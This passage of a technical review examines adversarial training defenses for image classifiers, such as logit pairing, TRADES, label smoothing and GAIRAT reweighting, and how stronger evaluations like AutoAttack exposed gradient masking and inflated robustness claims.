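where D measures the distance between the two sets of logits and δ* is the perturbation that the training attack finds. In this version, the correct label affects only the loss on the clean image. The adversarial image enters only through the pairing penalty, and as the example of halved logits shows, a network can reduce that penalty while still misclassifying the image.

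Engstrom and colleagues also suspected that training on targeted attacks contributed to the defense's failure. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class, while the min-max objective calls for the perturbation that most raises the loss for the correct class. For example, a small change might make the network classify a picture of a beagle as a basset hound. If the training attack targets "teapot", it may never find that change, and then the network won't learn to resist it. Engstrom and colleagues point out that Athalye and colleagues recommended targeted attacks for evaluating ImageNet classifiers, which doesn't justify training on them. A defense that withstands only targeted attacks is also weaker than one that withstands untargeted attacks.

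The remaining possible explanation for the high scores was the shape of the loss. "Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing" plotted the loss around test images along two directions, the sign of the gradient and a random pattern of +1s and −1s. For some images, the loss was unusually low and bumpy close to the image. PGD needed more steps to climb such a surface than it did on an ordinary network, which explains why the model scored well against short attacks.

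These were plausible explanations, but Engstrom and colleagues did not train new networks to test them. Other researchers later ran experiments relevant to all three.

### The unreleased models

According to Engstrom and colleagues, Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence but said that the numbers in their paper came from other, unreleased models. They were still investigating those models when Engstrom and colleagues published their test.

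The 0.6% figure applies to one released network, so it does not refute the 27.9% measured on another. The difference may matter because the released network's label loss used only clean images, while the paper mainly recommends combining pairing with mixed batches. Nobody outside the original team could check the unreleased models, so the best evidence about the recommended version comes from researchers who trained it themselves.

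### Step size and random restarts

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained networks with all three pairing methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They first searched for the step size and number of steps that made PGD most effective. They then repeated the attack from many random starting points and counted an image as robust only if the network classified it correctly every time. Each test used 1,000 randomly chosen images.

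The table shows their MNIST results at a budget of 76.5/255, or 0.3. The first attack column is the usual test for this dataset.

| Training method | Clean | 40 steps of 2.55/255 | 200 steps of 50/255 | The same, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, label loss on clean images only | 98.5% | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
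| PGD training on mixed batches | 99.1% | 95.6% | 93.1% | 88.2% |

For logit squeezing, more and larger attack steps removed almost half of the measured robustness, and restarts removed most of the rest. With steps of 2.55/255, a pixel value can move 102/255 in 40 steps, but the permitted range is 153/255 wide. Steps of 50/255 can cross the whole range in four steps and can also jump over small bumps in the loss.

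Restarts matter because the loss surfaces of these networks have many separate peaks, and PGD usually ends on one near its starting point. Mosbach and colleagues ran PGD 10,000 times on single images and plotted the final loss of each run. For some images, only a few runs reached a loss above −ln(0.1), or about 2.30. A loss above this value means the network gives the correct class a probability below 10%. The other nine classes then share more than 90%, so at least one must be more probable than the correct class, and the network must misclassify the image.

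Suppose 1 in 1,000 starting points leads to an adversarial example. A single run will almost certainly miss it, and there is about a 90% chance that 100 runs will all miss it. With 10,000 runs, that chance falls to about 0.005%. An evaluator who stops at 100 restarts could therefore count most such images as robust.

Mosbach and colleagues also tried SPSA, an attack that estimates the slope of the loss from small random changes to the image instead of computing gradients. From a single starting point, it left clean logit pairing with 44.8% accuracy and logit squeezing with 54.1%. Avoiding gradients was not enough by itself, since an attack that climbs the estimated slope can get stuck on the same peaks in the loss as PGD.

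Logit squeezing and clean logit pairing made adversarial examples harder to find but removed almost none of them. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual size, logit squeezing's accuracy fell from 27.0% under ten-step PGD to 1.7% under an attack with 400 larger steps and 100 restarts. Clean logit pairing's accuracy fell from 2.8% to zero. On Tiny ImageNet, both methods ended with accuracy below 1%.

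The full MNIST attack needs up to two million gradient computations per image. On their code page, *evaluating logit pairing methods*, Mosbach and colleagues asked for attacks that could break these networks with less computation. *Square Attack* (2019) describes one. It changes randomly chosen squares of the image and keeps a change only if it helps the attack, so misleading gradients don't affect it. With at most 20,000 queries per image, it did about as well against clean logit pairing and logit squeezing as PGD with many restarts.

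### What pairing adds to adversarial training

Adversarial logit pairing did better than related methods that need less compute, but not on every dataset. When the label loss used only clean images, it kept 88.9% accuracy on MNIST and 10.7% on CIFAR-10, slightly more than adversarial training on both. On Tiny ImageNet, the same version kept 0.8%.

Mosbach and colleagues also tested a Tiny ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released, which was not the network Engstrom and colleagues tested. It had been pretrained on the full ImageNet dataset, which helps explain its high clean accuracy of 72.0%. Under ten steps of PGD, its accuracy was 31.8%, close to the figure in the original paper. With 400 larger steps, accuracy fell to 10.0%, and with 100 restarts it fell to 3.6%.

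The next table compares adversarial training with and without pairing, under the strongest PGD attack on each dataset. In the Tiny ImageNet rows, the test attacks target random classes.

| Dataset and training method | Without pairing | With pairing |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, mixed batches | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| MNIST, adversarial images only | 88.0% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, mixed batches | 7.3% | 10.5% |
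| CIFAR-10, adversarial images only | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, mixed batches, targeted | 9.4% | 13.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, mixed batches, untargeted | 17.9% | 20.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial images only, targeted | 16.3% | 16.5% |

Pairing raised robust accuracy by about two to four points in all four comparisons with mixed batches. With untargeted mixed batches, it added 2.2 points but lowered clean accuracy from 54.7% to 37.4%. When the label loss used only adversarial images, pairing made no useful difference or lowered robust accuracy. In one such comparison, robust accuracy rose from 16.3% to 16.5%, a difference of two images out of 1,000, while clean accuracy fell from 41.2% to 37.0%.

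Mosbach and colleagues were not sure that even the gains with mixed batches reflected real robustness, since pairing might only have distorted the loss enough to make their attacks fail too.

The Tiny ImageNet results partly support the suspicion about targeted training. With mixed batches and no pairing, accuracy was 9.4% after training on attacks toward the least likely class and 17.9% after training on untargeted attacks. Without clean images, targeted training did better, at 16.3% compared with 12.5% for untargeted training. But the untargeted network reached only 19.6% accuracy on clean images, so it had hardly learned the task. When pairing was used and the label loss covered only clean images, training on untargeted attacks still gave an accuracy of only 1.4%.

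### A weak baseline and a problem with mixed batches

The ImageNet claim also depended on a comparison with PGD training, for which Kannan and colleagues had measured only 3.9% accuracy. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, achieved much higher accuracy without pairing. They trained ResNet-101 only on adversarial images, using a 30-step attack and 128 processors. ResNet-101 reached 49.7% accuracy, and the deeper ResNet-152 reached 52.5%, against ten-step PGD with a budget of 16 and random target classes.

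Xie and colleagues cautioned that their networks and programs differed in many ways from those of Kannan and colleagues. Still, Kannan and colleagues' ResNet-101 reached only 30.2% with pairing. PGD training could work on ImageNet, and much of pairing's apparent benefit came from comparing it with an unsuccessful attempt at PGD training.

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, then compared three methods under equal conditions by training a ResNet-152 on ImageNet with each and attacking it with 2,000 steps of targeted PGD. Accuracy was 20.9% after training on mixed batches of clean and adversarial images, 23.0% with logit pairing added, and 39.2% after training only on adversarial images. Only the last network's accuracy leveled off as the number of attack steps increased.

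Xie and Yuille traced the problem to batch normalization, a common type of layer that rescales each internal feature using its average and spread over the current batch. Clean and adversarial images produce different averages and spreads, so those computed over a mixed batch suit neither kind of image. They gave each kind its own normalization layers and shared the rest of the network. The table shows accuracy under the 2,000-step attack. The right-hand column gives the results using the layers for adversarial images.

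| Training images | Shared normalization | Separate normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and adversarial | 20.9% | 38.3% |
| Clean and adversarial, with pairing | 23.0% | 35.3% |
| Adversarial only | 39.2% | not applicable |

Clean images did almost no harm when they were normalized separately. This supports part of Engstrom and colleagues' first explanation. Clean images did weaken the networks, but most of the damage came from the normalization layers rather than from the loss on clean images.

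It may also explain why pairing helped only with mixed batches in Mosbach and colleagues' tests. Pairing draws the outputs for clean and adversarial images together, which may have offset some of the damage from mixing the images in a batch. When Xie and Yuille removed that damage another way, pairing reduced robust accuracy by three points.

Their network with pairing and shared normalization was far more robust than the released one, and they attribute the difference mainly to training settings. A network trained with adversarial logit pairing can therefore be robust on ImageNet, although the best network in this comparison did not use it.

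### Why TRADES held up

TRADES, a method by Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, also ties the outputs for clean and adversarial images together. It starts from a simple decomposition:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{clean error}+\text{boundary error}$$

The boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that some permitted perturbation would push across the boundary into another class. To reduce both parts, TRADES minimizes

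$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(z(x),y\big)+\frac1\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(z(x),\,z(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual loss on the clean image. The second term, a penalty, is the largest difference between the network's output for the clean image and its output for any permitted variant. The penalty is divided by λ, so a smaller λ makes it stronger.

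TRADES applies the label loss only to clean images, but the released pairing network was trained that way too, so a clean-image loss is not enough to explain that network's failure. The two objectives differ in how they choose the perturbation and measure disagreement.

Adversarial logit pairing first looks for a perturbation that makes some wrong class more likely, then penalizes the distance between the logits of the clean and perturbed images. That distance may be much larger for another perturbation within the budget, where the penalty is not applied. TRADES instead looks for the perturbation that makes its own penalty largest. Because that penalty is smallest at the clean image and has zero gradient there, the program adds a very small amount of random noise before starting the search.

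The choice of disagreement measure matters because the distance between logits does not reliably predict whether the label changes. In a hypothetical example with two classes, the network chooses the class with the higher logit.

| Clean logits | Adversarial logits | Label changes | Squared distance | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | (0, 0.1) | yes | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| (10, 0) | (5, 0) | no | 25 | 0.007 |

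The squared distance is 1,250 times larger for the harmless perturbation than for the successful one. TRADES uses cross-entropy, which is computed after converting the logits to probabilities and is about 100 times larger for the successful perturbation than for the harmless one. Shrinking all the logits, which lowers the pairing penalty, would move the cross-entropy toward 0.69, its value when the network gives both classes equal probability.

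For two classes, Zhang and colleagues proved that a penalty of this kind limits the boundary error. Their network outputs a single score f, whose sign gives the class. The penalty is φ(f(x)f(x+δ)/λ), where φ is a loss that falls as its input rises and is at least 1 at zero. If a perturbation changes the sign of the score, the product is negative and the penalty is at least 1. The boundary error therefore cannot exceed the average worst-case penalty.

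This guarantee assumes an exact maximum, which PGD can't provide, and Zhang and colleagues describe their algorithm for more than two classes as heuristic. TRADES therefore still needs testing with strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255 and 1/λ = 6, its accuracy was 56.61% under 20 steps of PGD and 56.43% under 1,000. Mądry and colleagues' network had 47.04% accuracy in the same 20-step test. Accuracy on unperturbed images was 84.92% for TRADES and 87.30% for PGD training.

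As expected, TRADES also became more robust with a stronger penalty. With a smaller network, raising the penalty weight 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

The change of 0.18 points between 20 and 1,000 steps is far smaller than the collapse of the released pairing network, but the tests used different data and budgets. None of these studies swapped one part of TRADES for the corresponding part of adversarial logit pairing, so it remains unclear whether the attack or the measure of disagreement matters more.

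### Pairing in recent one-step methods

Logit pairing has since returned in fast adversarial training. The one-step method that Pan combined with weight resets in 2026 minimizes

$$L(z_c,y)+\frac{\gamma}{B}\,\|Z_c-Z_a\|_*+m\,\|z_c-z_a\|_2^2$$

where z_c and z_a are the logits of a clean image and its adversarial version. The last term is the penalty that Kannan and colleagues introduced. The middle term applies a similar penalty to all B images in a batch at once. Z_c and Z_a are tables with one row of logits per image, and the double bars with a star stand for the sum of the singular values, a measure of a table's overall size. The label loss again uses only clean images.

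This time the measured robustness held up under strong attacks. With resets, the method kept about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and a second strong attack gave almost the same result. The Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, found almost no adversarial examples that the gradient attacks had missed. By contrast, ordinary gradient attacks had missed most adversarial examples for the low-compute pairing methods of 2018.

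Pan trains against an untargeted attack with a budget of 8/255, half of what Kannan and colleagues used on ImageNet. In his experiments, the pairing penalty without the batch penalty gave stable training but less robustness. He also tried comparing the adversarial logits with those at the attack's random starting point instead of those for the clean image. The network then learned to flatten the gradient that the attack follows, and its robustness disappeared. However, FGSM-PGI also makes a comparison with a starting point, using saved perturbations, and has held up well.

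## New losses and example weights that inflated measured robustness

Other variants of adversarial training replace the loss, soften the labels or weight training examples unequally. These changes can alter the scale of the logits. The usual PGD attack follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which depends on that scale, so a network may score well under PGD only because the gradient has become less useful for finding adversarial examples.

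### How large logits hide the gradient

For an image with correct class y, the cross-entropy gradient is

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y\big)$$

where z_i is the logit of class i and p_i is the probability the network gives that class. Each term points toward one wrong class, and p_i sets how much that term counts.

Suppose there are two classes, with logits of 40 for the correct one and 0 for the other. The wrong class has a probability of about 4×10⁻¹⁸, and the gradient is similarly small. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so its size would not matter in exact arithmetic. But networks usually run in single precision, where the largest number below 1 is about 1 − 6×10⁻⁸. The probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1, and the part of the gradient that would lower its score becomes zero. Once the gap between the logits exceeds about 100, the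 part that would raise the wrong class's score also becomes zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

Dividing both logits by 10 reduces the gap from 40 to 4 without changing any prediction. The wrong class then has a probability of 1.8%, and the gradient is usable again.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every entry of the network's cross-entropy gradient was zero, so PGD hardly worked. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack far more effective. The network's clean accuracy was 81.3%. An improved version of PGD using the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy only to 79.7%, while a combination of attacks reduced it to 40.2%.

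Large logits can also arise without any defense. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found losses below 10⁻⁸ on many images where attacks had failed against ordinarily trained networks. They point out that large weights alone can widen the gaps between logits. They tried dividing the logits, but aiming the attack at the second most likely class generally worked better. Aiming at that class lowered one ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under PGD at 4/255 from 6.26% to 0.10%. It had a larger effect on FGSM, lowering a wide network's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 19.8% to 3.4%.

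### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein blamed many inflated scores on two choices in standard PGD, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. They replaced both, then combined the result with two existing attacks of different kinds. The combination, AutoAttack, has four parts:

- Auto-PGD, their version of PGD, on the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on a new loss, repeated with each of nine wrong classes as the target.
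- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, also with nine targets.
- The Square Attack, which uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The settings are the same for every defense, so an evaluator can't weaken the test by choosing a poor step size.

Auto-PGD begins with steps of 2ε, the full width of the budget, and carries over part of each previous move as momentum. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved then. After halving, it returns to the best point. The early steps explore the whole budget, and the later ones search a small region more closely.

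The new loss is the difference of logits ratio, DLR:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the network classifies the image correctly and positive when it doesn't.

With logits of 40, 0 and −10, and the first class correct, the loss is −40/50, or −0.8. Dividing the logits by 10 gives −4/5, the same value, and adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the loss either. The denominator uses the third-largest logit because using the second-largest would make the ratio −1 for every correctly classified image, leaving the attack no gradient to follow. The targeted version replaces the wrong class with the largest logit by a chosen wrong class and adjusts the denominator.

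The Carlini–Wagner loss, or margin loss, is an older alternative that uses only the numerator. Its gradient doesn't vanish when the network is confident, but the gradient's size still depends on the scale of the logits.

The choice of loss mattered much more than the step size. Across 43 networks, average accuracy was 54.8% under the most reliable fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy loss. Switching to Auto-PGD with the same loss lowered it to 54.0%, and then replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowered it to 48.5%.

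### Re-testing published defenses

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers, most of them from recent leading conferences. Of the 49 networks without random components, 48 had lower accuracy than their designers had reported. The median drop was about four points. Thirteen networks lost more than 10 points, and eight of those lost more than 30. The exception scored 0.03 points above its published figure, which its designers had measured with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack.

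The table compares variants that kept adversarial training, all on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255. The first five fell further below their claimed accuracy than the last four. The "Cross-entropy" column gives accuracy under Auto-PGD with that loss alone.

| Variant | Clean | Claimed | Cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 60.6% | 64.4% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.3% | 68.7% | 71.4% | 36.5% |
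| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.8% | 66.9% | 69.6% | 26.9% |
| Max-Mahalanobis center loss | 80.9% | 55.0% | 57.1% | 43.5% |
| MMA | 84.4% | 47.2% | 50.1% | 41.4% |
| PGD training | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.0% |
| PGD training, early stopping | 85.3% | 58.0% | 57.0% | 53.4% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.4% | 55.3% | 53.1% |
| Local linearity penalty | 86.3% | 52.8% | 55.7% | 52.8% |

Feature scattering perturbs a batch of images together to move their internal features as far as possible from those of the clean batch. Adversarial interpolation instead moves an image's features toward those of another image. Bilateral adversarial training perturbs the labels as well as the images, and its choice of attack targets matters for label leaking. The center loss replaces cross-entropy, and MMA gives each training image its own perturbation budget.

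A better optimizer on the cross-entropy loss would not have exposed the problem in any of the first five methods, because Auto-PGD on that loss left their accuracy higher than their designers had claimed. For PGD training, the same attack came within a percentage point of the full AutoAttack result.

Measured robustness also depended on which classes the attack targeted. Auto-PGD with the untargeted DLR loss left feature scattering with 49.0% robust accuracy, and trying nine target classes reduced this to 37.3%. The same change reduced adversarial interpolation from 49.4% to 37.5%, but PGD training lost less than two points. A network may have an adversarial example in a class that initially seems unlikely, and an attack that always pursues the highest-scoring wrong class can miss it.

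Feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and bilateral training still provided real robustness, but less than PGD training, and their clean accuracy was three to six points higher. That can be a reasonable compromise, but their designers had claimed large gains in robustness. On a smaller network, the center loss turned out to give about the same robustness as PGD training. The robust accuracy of a network trained with that loss but without adversarial training fell from a claimed 31.4% to 0.0%, so adversarial training probably provided nearly all the robustness that remained.

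### Label smoothing

Feature scattering also trains on smoothed labels, which assign the correct class less than full probability and share the rest among the other classes. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) suspected that label smoothing produced much of the method's measured robustness. They suspected the same of AvMixup, a related method that trains on mixtures of clean and adversarial images.

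To test this, they built a deliberately weak method called Mask-AT. It adds uniform noise to an image, takes one FGSM step, clips the result to a budget of 8/255 and trains on smoothed labels. Before clipping, the noise can be several times larger than the budget. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD.

With ordinary labels and noise of up to six times the budget, the network's accuracy under PGD was 0%. Increasing the label smoothing, with no other change to the training, raised it to about 75%, and clean accuracy stayed high throughout. Most of this effect disappeared when ten attack steps replaced the FGSM step.

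They exposed the masking with a guided attack, which takes its directions from a second network whose gradients are reliable. The attack pushes the defended network's output away from its output on the clean image and toward the second network's output on the perturbed image. The table gives accuracy for wide networks, all trained with smoothed labels. PGD and the margin attack used 100 steps, and the guided attack used 50.

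| Training method and dataset | PGD | Margin loss | Guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-AT, CIFAR-10 | 72.9% | 64.6% | 29.7% |
| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 68.6% | 60.6% | 40.9% |
| AvMixup, CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 59.7% | 46.4% |
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 46.8% | 45.8% | 44.7% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 53.1% | 52.0% | 51.9% |
| Mask-AT, CIFAR-100 | 39.5% | 25.2% | 1.6% |
| Feature scattering, CIFAR-100 | 42.0% | 24.6% | 1.1% |
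| AvMixup, CIFAR-100 | 43.2% | 27.4% | 1.9% |
| PGD training, CIFAR-100 | 25.6% | 23.6% | 23.4% |

On CIFAR-100, feature scattering and AvMixup had almost no robustness, although they had appeared far more robust than PGD training under PGD attacks. AutoAttack's components could also have revealed this, since Auto-PGD with the DLR loss left feature scattering with 3.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 in the same study.

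The smoothed labels may be one reason the cross-entropy attack fails. The strongest smoothing in the experiment assigns a probability of 25% to the correct class and about 8.3% to each of the nine others. In a network that matches these labels, the correct class's logit is only ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than the others. Because all nine wrong classes have the same probability, the cross-entropy gradient points toward all of them at once. An attack only needs to raise one wrong class above the correct one, so most of this effort may be wasted.

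This can't be the whole explanation, because the margin loss concentrates on the strongest rival class, yet it lowered Mask-AT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only eight points, compared with 43 for the guided attack. Naseer and colleagues attribute the masking to a loss surface that is smooth near the training images but not farther away. The experiment supports this account, but their sketched proof does not, because it claims that label smoothing always weakens the gradients used in training, which isn't true in general. For example, if a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the gradient at that logit has size 0.01 with an ordinary label and 0.09 with a smoothed label of 0.9.

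They also wrote that feature scattering and AvMixup generally pass the tests for masking that Athalye and colleagues proposed. AutoAttack's results contradict this for feature scattering. The gradient-free Square Attack reduced accuracy to 59.1%, while Auto-PGD, a white-box attack, reduced it only to 64.4% using the cross-entropy loss. A gradient-free attack beating a white-box one is one of the listed warning signs of masking.

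### GAIRAT and the weight of each example

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) changes how much each training image counts. In *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) observed that even large networks struggle to fit adversarial training data. They argued that a network should use its limited capacity on images close to the boundary between classes. Images far from the boundary are already hard to attack, and they become more numerous during training. The researchers suggested that learning mostly from these images leads to robust overfitting.

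GAIRAT estimates an image's distance from the boundary by counting how many PGD steps it survives. The training program runs K steps of PGD and records κ, the number of steps before the network misclassifies the image. An image that is wrong from the start gets κ = 0, and one that survives the whole attack gets κ = K. The weight is

$$w=\frac{1+\tanh\!\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

The program then rescales the weights so that they average 1 within each batch and multiplies each image's adversarial loss by its weight. All weights are equal during the first part of training, because a poorly trained network provides little information about which images are hard.

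With ten steps and λ = −1, a common setting, the weights before rescaling are as follows.

| Steps survived | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.9997 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.0025 | 0.000006 |

GAIRAT thus gives an image that survives all ten attack steps about 1/160,000 of the weight of one that fails immediately. In *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that about four fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images had weights below 0.2 in a GAIRAT network.

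GAIRAT's reported gains were large. At the best checkpoints, a wide network trained with GAIRAT had 57.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 52.0% for ordinary PGD training, and its clean accuracy was only 1.2 points lower. Under PGD with 40 steps and five restarts, the accuracies were 55.6% and 51.3%. At the end of training, they were 53.8% and 46.7% in the first test, and 50.3% and 46.1% in the second. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues presented the method in a talk at the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations.

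### Multiplying the logits

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (March 2021), Hitaj and colleagues changed the attack only by multiplying the network's logits by 10 before computing the cross-entropy. For a GAIRAT network trained only on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD fell from 55% to 44%. In the original comparison, PGD training had scored higher than that under unscaled 20-step PGD, with 52.0% at its best checkpoint and 46.7% at the end of training.

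Hitaj and colleagues argued that GAIRAT rescales the loss in favor of certain images, which leaves the network vulnerable to attacks that scale the logits. They cited Croce and Hein's rescaling experiment in support. But Croce and Hein divided the logits, which were so large that the gradient vanished. Multiplying them would have made that problem worse, so GAIRAT's gradient masking must work differently.

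The gradient formula suggests how multiplying the logits by a constant can help an attack. In a made-up example with ten classes, the correct class has a logit of 1, its strongest rival 0.5 and the other eight 0. The rival has only 17% of the probability given to wrong classes, so the gradient points mostly toward the other eight. Multiplying by 10 changes the logits to 10, 5 and 0. The rival's share rises to 95%, and the attack concentrates on this class, which is the easiest to reach. The wrong classes still have a combined probability of about 0.7%, which single precision can easily represent.

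GAIRAT could plausibly produce such small logits because it almost stops training on an image once the image survives the attack, so training then does little to make the network more confident about that image. The margin loss also focuses on the highest-scoring wrong class, and it too is much more effective than cross-entropy against GAIRAT. The cross-entropy gradient vanishes when logits are large and spreads across the wrong classes when they are small. A scale-invariant loss such as DLR avoids both problems.

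On a ResNet-18, the loss of robustness was greater. Gao and colleagues measured 32.6% accuracy under AutoAttack for GAIRAT and 48.6% for PGD training. In *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023) trained their own networks and measured similar figures, 32.9% and 47.9%. With a wide network, they measured 42.3% and 51.9%. The two gradient-free attacks they tried on the wide GAIRAT network each left about 52% accuracy, while 100-step PGD left 57%. With PGD training, the gradient-free attacks were weaker than PGD, as expected.

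GAIRAT did better when training included extra images with automatically generated labels, reaching about 59% accuracy under AutoAttack. A network by Carmon and colleagues, which used extra data but not GAIRAT's weights, reached 59.5%. The weights apparently did less harm here, but there is no sign that they helped.

### The reply and its limits

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that GAIRAT defends very well against PGD, the attack used in training, but "cannot perform equally well on all existing attacks". They added that nobody should expect training on one attack to protect against all others, and proposed including more attacks in training as future work.

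This argument fails because the margin attack and AutoAttack make the same kind of change within the same per-pixel budget, and PGD training loses only a few points of accuracy when the attack changes.

Gao and colleagues, two of whom had worked on GAIRAT, trained it on the margin attack instead and tested it with the same attack, but it was still less robust than ordinary adversarial training. They concluded that the step-count weights suit only PGD.

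They also found that an image's vulnerability depends on the attack. The 10,000 training images most vulnerable to PGD were largely different from the 10,000 most vulnerable to the margin attack. Weights computed from PGD can therefore cause training to neglect images that another attack could easily make the network misclassify.

The step count is also an unreliable measure of distance from the boundary. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, gave an example in which PGD stopped making progress after 14 steps and still had not fooled the network after 50, so GAIRAT would treat the image as very safe. A similar attack with momentum and better step sizes succeeded at the 15th step. They also found that some images with the maximum count of 10 were safe and others were close to the boundary.

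### Corrected weights

Later methods tried to keep the idea of weighting without these faults. Gao and colleagues proposed LRAT, which creates several adversarial versions of each image with different attacks and weights them against one another. It also guarantees each image a minimum total weight, so training can't ignore any image. LRAT avoided the earlier methods' loss of robustness, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was about the same as that of PGD training. On a ResNet-18, LRAT had 48.60% accuracy and PGD training had 48.57%, while on a wide network they had 46.13% and 46.21%.

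Wang and colleagues, three of whom had worked on GAIRAT, replaced the step count with the probability margin, the probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely wrong class:

$$PM=p_y-\max_{j\neq y}p_j,\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma(PM-\beta)}}$$

MAIL gives less weight to images with larger margins. The constant β sets the margin at which the weight is one half, and γ sets how sharply the weight changes around that margin. Unlike the step count, the margin varies continuously and doesn't depend on the route the attack took. In the MAIL paper's tests, accuracy under AutoAttack was 36.3% with step-count weights and about 44% with margin weights.

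VIR, a method by Fakorede and colleagues, weights each image by multiplying two measures and adding a constant that keeps the weight above zero. The first measure grows as the network becomes less confident about the clean image, and the second grows with the difference between the network's outputs for the clean and adversarial versions. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over four runs. MART, an earlier method by Wang, Zou and colleagues, adds a penalty that counts more for images the network is unsure about.

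| Training method | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | Margin loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.1% | 51.6% | 51.8% | 47.9% |
| TRADES | 83.6% | 52.1% | 52.3% | 48.3% |
| MART | 80.3% | 54.0% | 49.3% | 47.6% |
| GAIRAT | 83.3% | 54.9% | 41.0% | 32.9% |
| MAIL | 84.3% | 55.3% | 48.9% | 44.2% |
| VIR | 84.6% | 56.4% | 52.2% | 48.2% |
| VIR with TRADES | 82.0% | 54.9% | 53.1% | 51.0% |

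All six variants were more robust than PGD training when attacked with PGD. Under AutoAttack, all six gains were smaller, and three variants were less robust than PGD training. MAIL recovered most of the robustness that GAIRAT lost but was still almost four points worse than training without weights.

VIR's lead over PGD training shrank from 4.8 points to 0.3, which is less than the standard deviation of the PGD-trained networks. The same kind of weighting applied to TRADES kept nearly all of its gain, scoring 2.7 points higher than TRADES alone, but it lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. It also improved on TRADES under AutoAttack on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. These results are the best evidence that weighting can help, though they come from the method's designers.

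A further experiment by Fakorede and colleagues traces the inflated scores to the extra weight placed on vulnerable images. When they weighted images only by the network's lack of confidence, accuracy under PGD rose from 51.6% to 54.5%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.9% to 45.5%. Weighting only by the difference between outputs changed neither figure by more than half a point. The researchers suggest that methods that favor vulnerable images neglect the less vulnerable ones too much.

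### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes measured robustness as particularly sensitive to the attack's settings and implementation. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) raised the number of attack steps from 10 to as many as 500. It reports that accuracy fell sharply for MART and for UIAT, another adversarial training variant, while its own method held up best. Because the paper proposes a competing method, this comparison needs independent confirmation.

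Even TRADES can mask its gradients, depending on training settings such as the batch size, the learning rate and the strength of the penalty. *Auto-ART* (2026) attributes this finding to Li and colleagues. The good AutoAttack result for the published TRADES network therefore doesn't guarantee that a newly trained one will be equally reliable.

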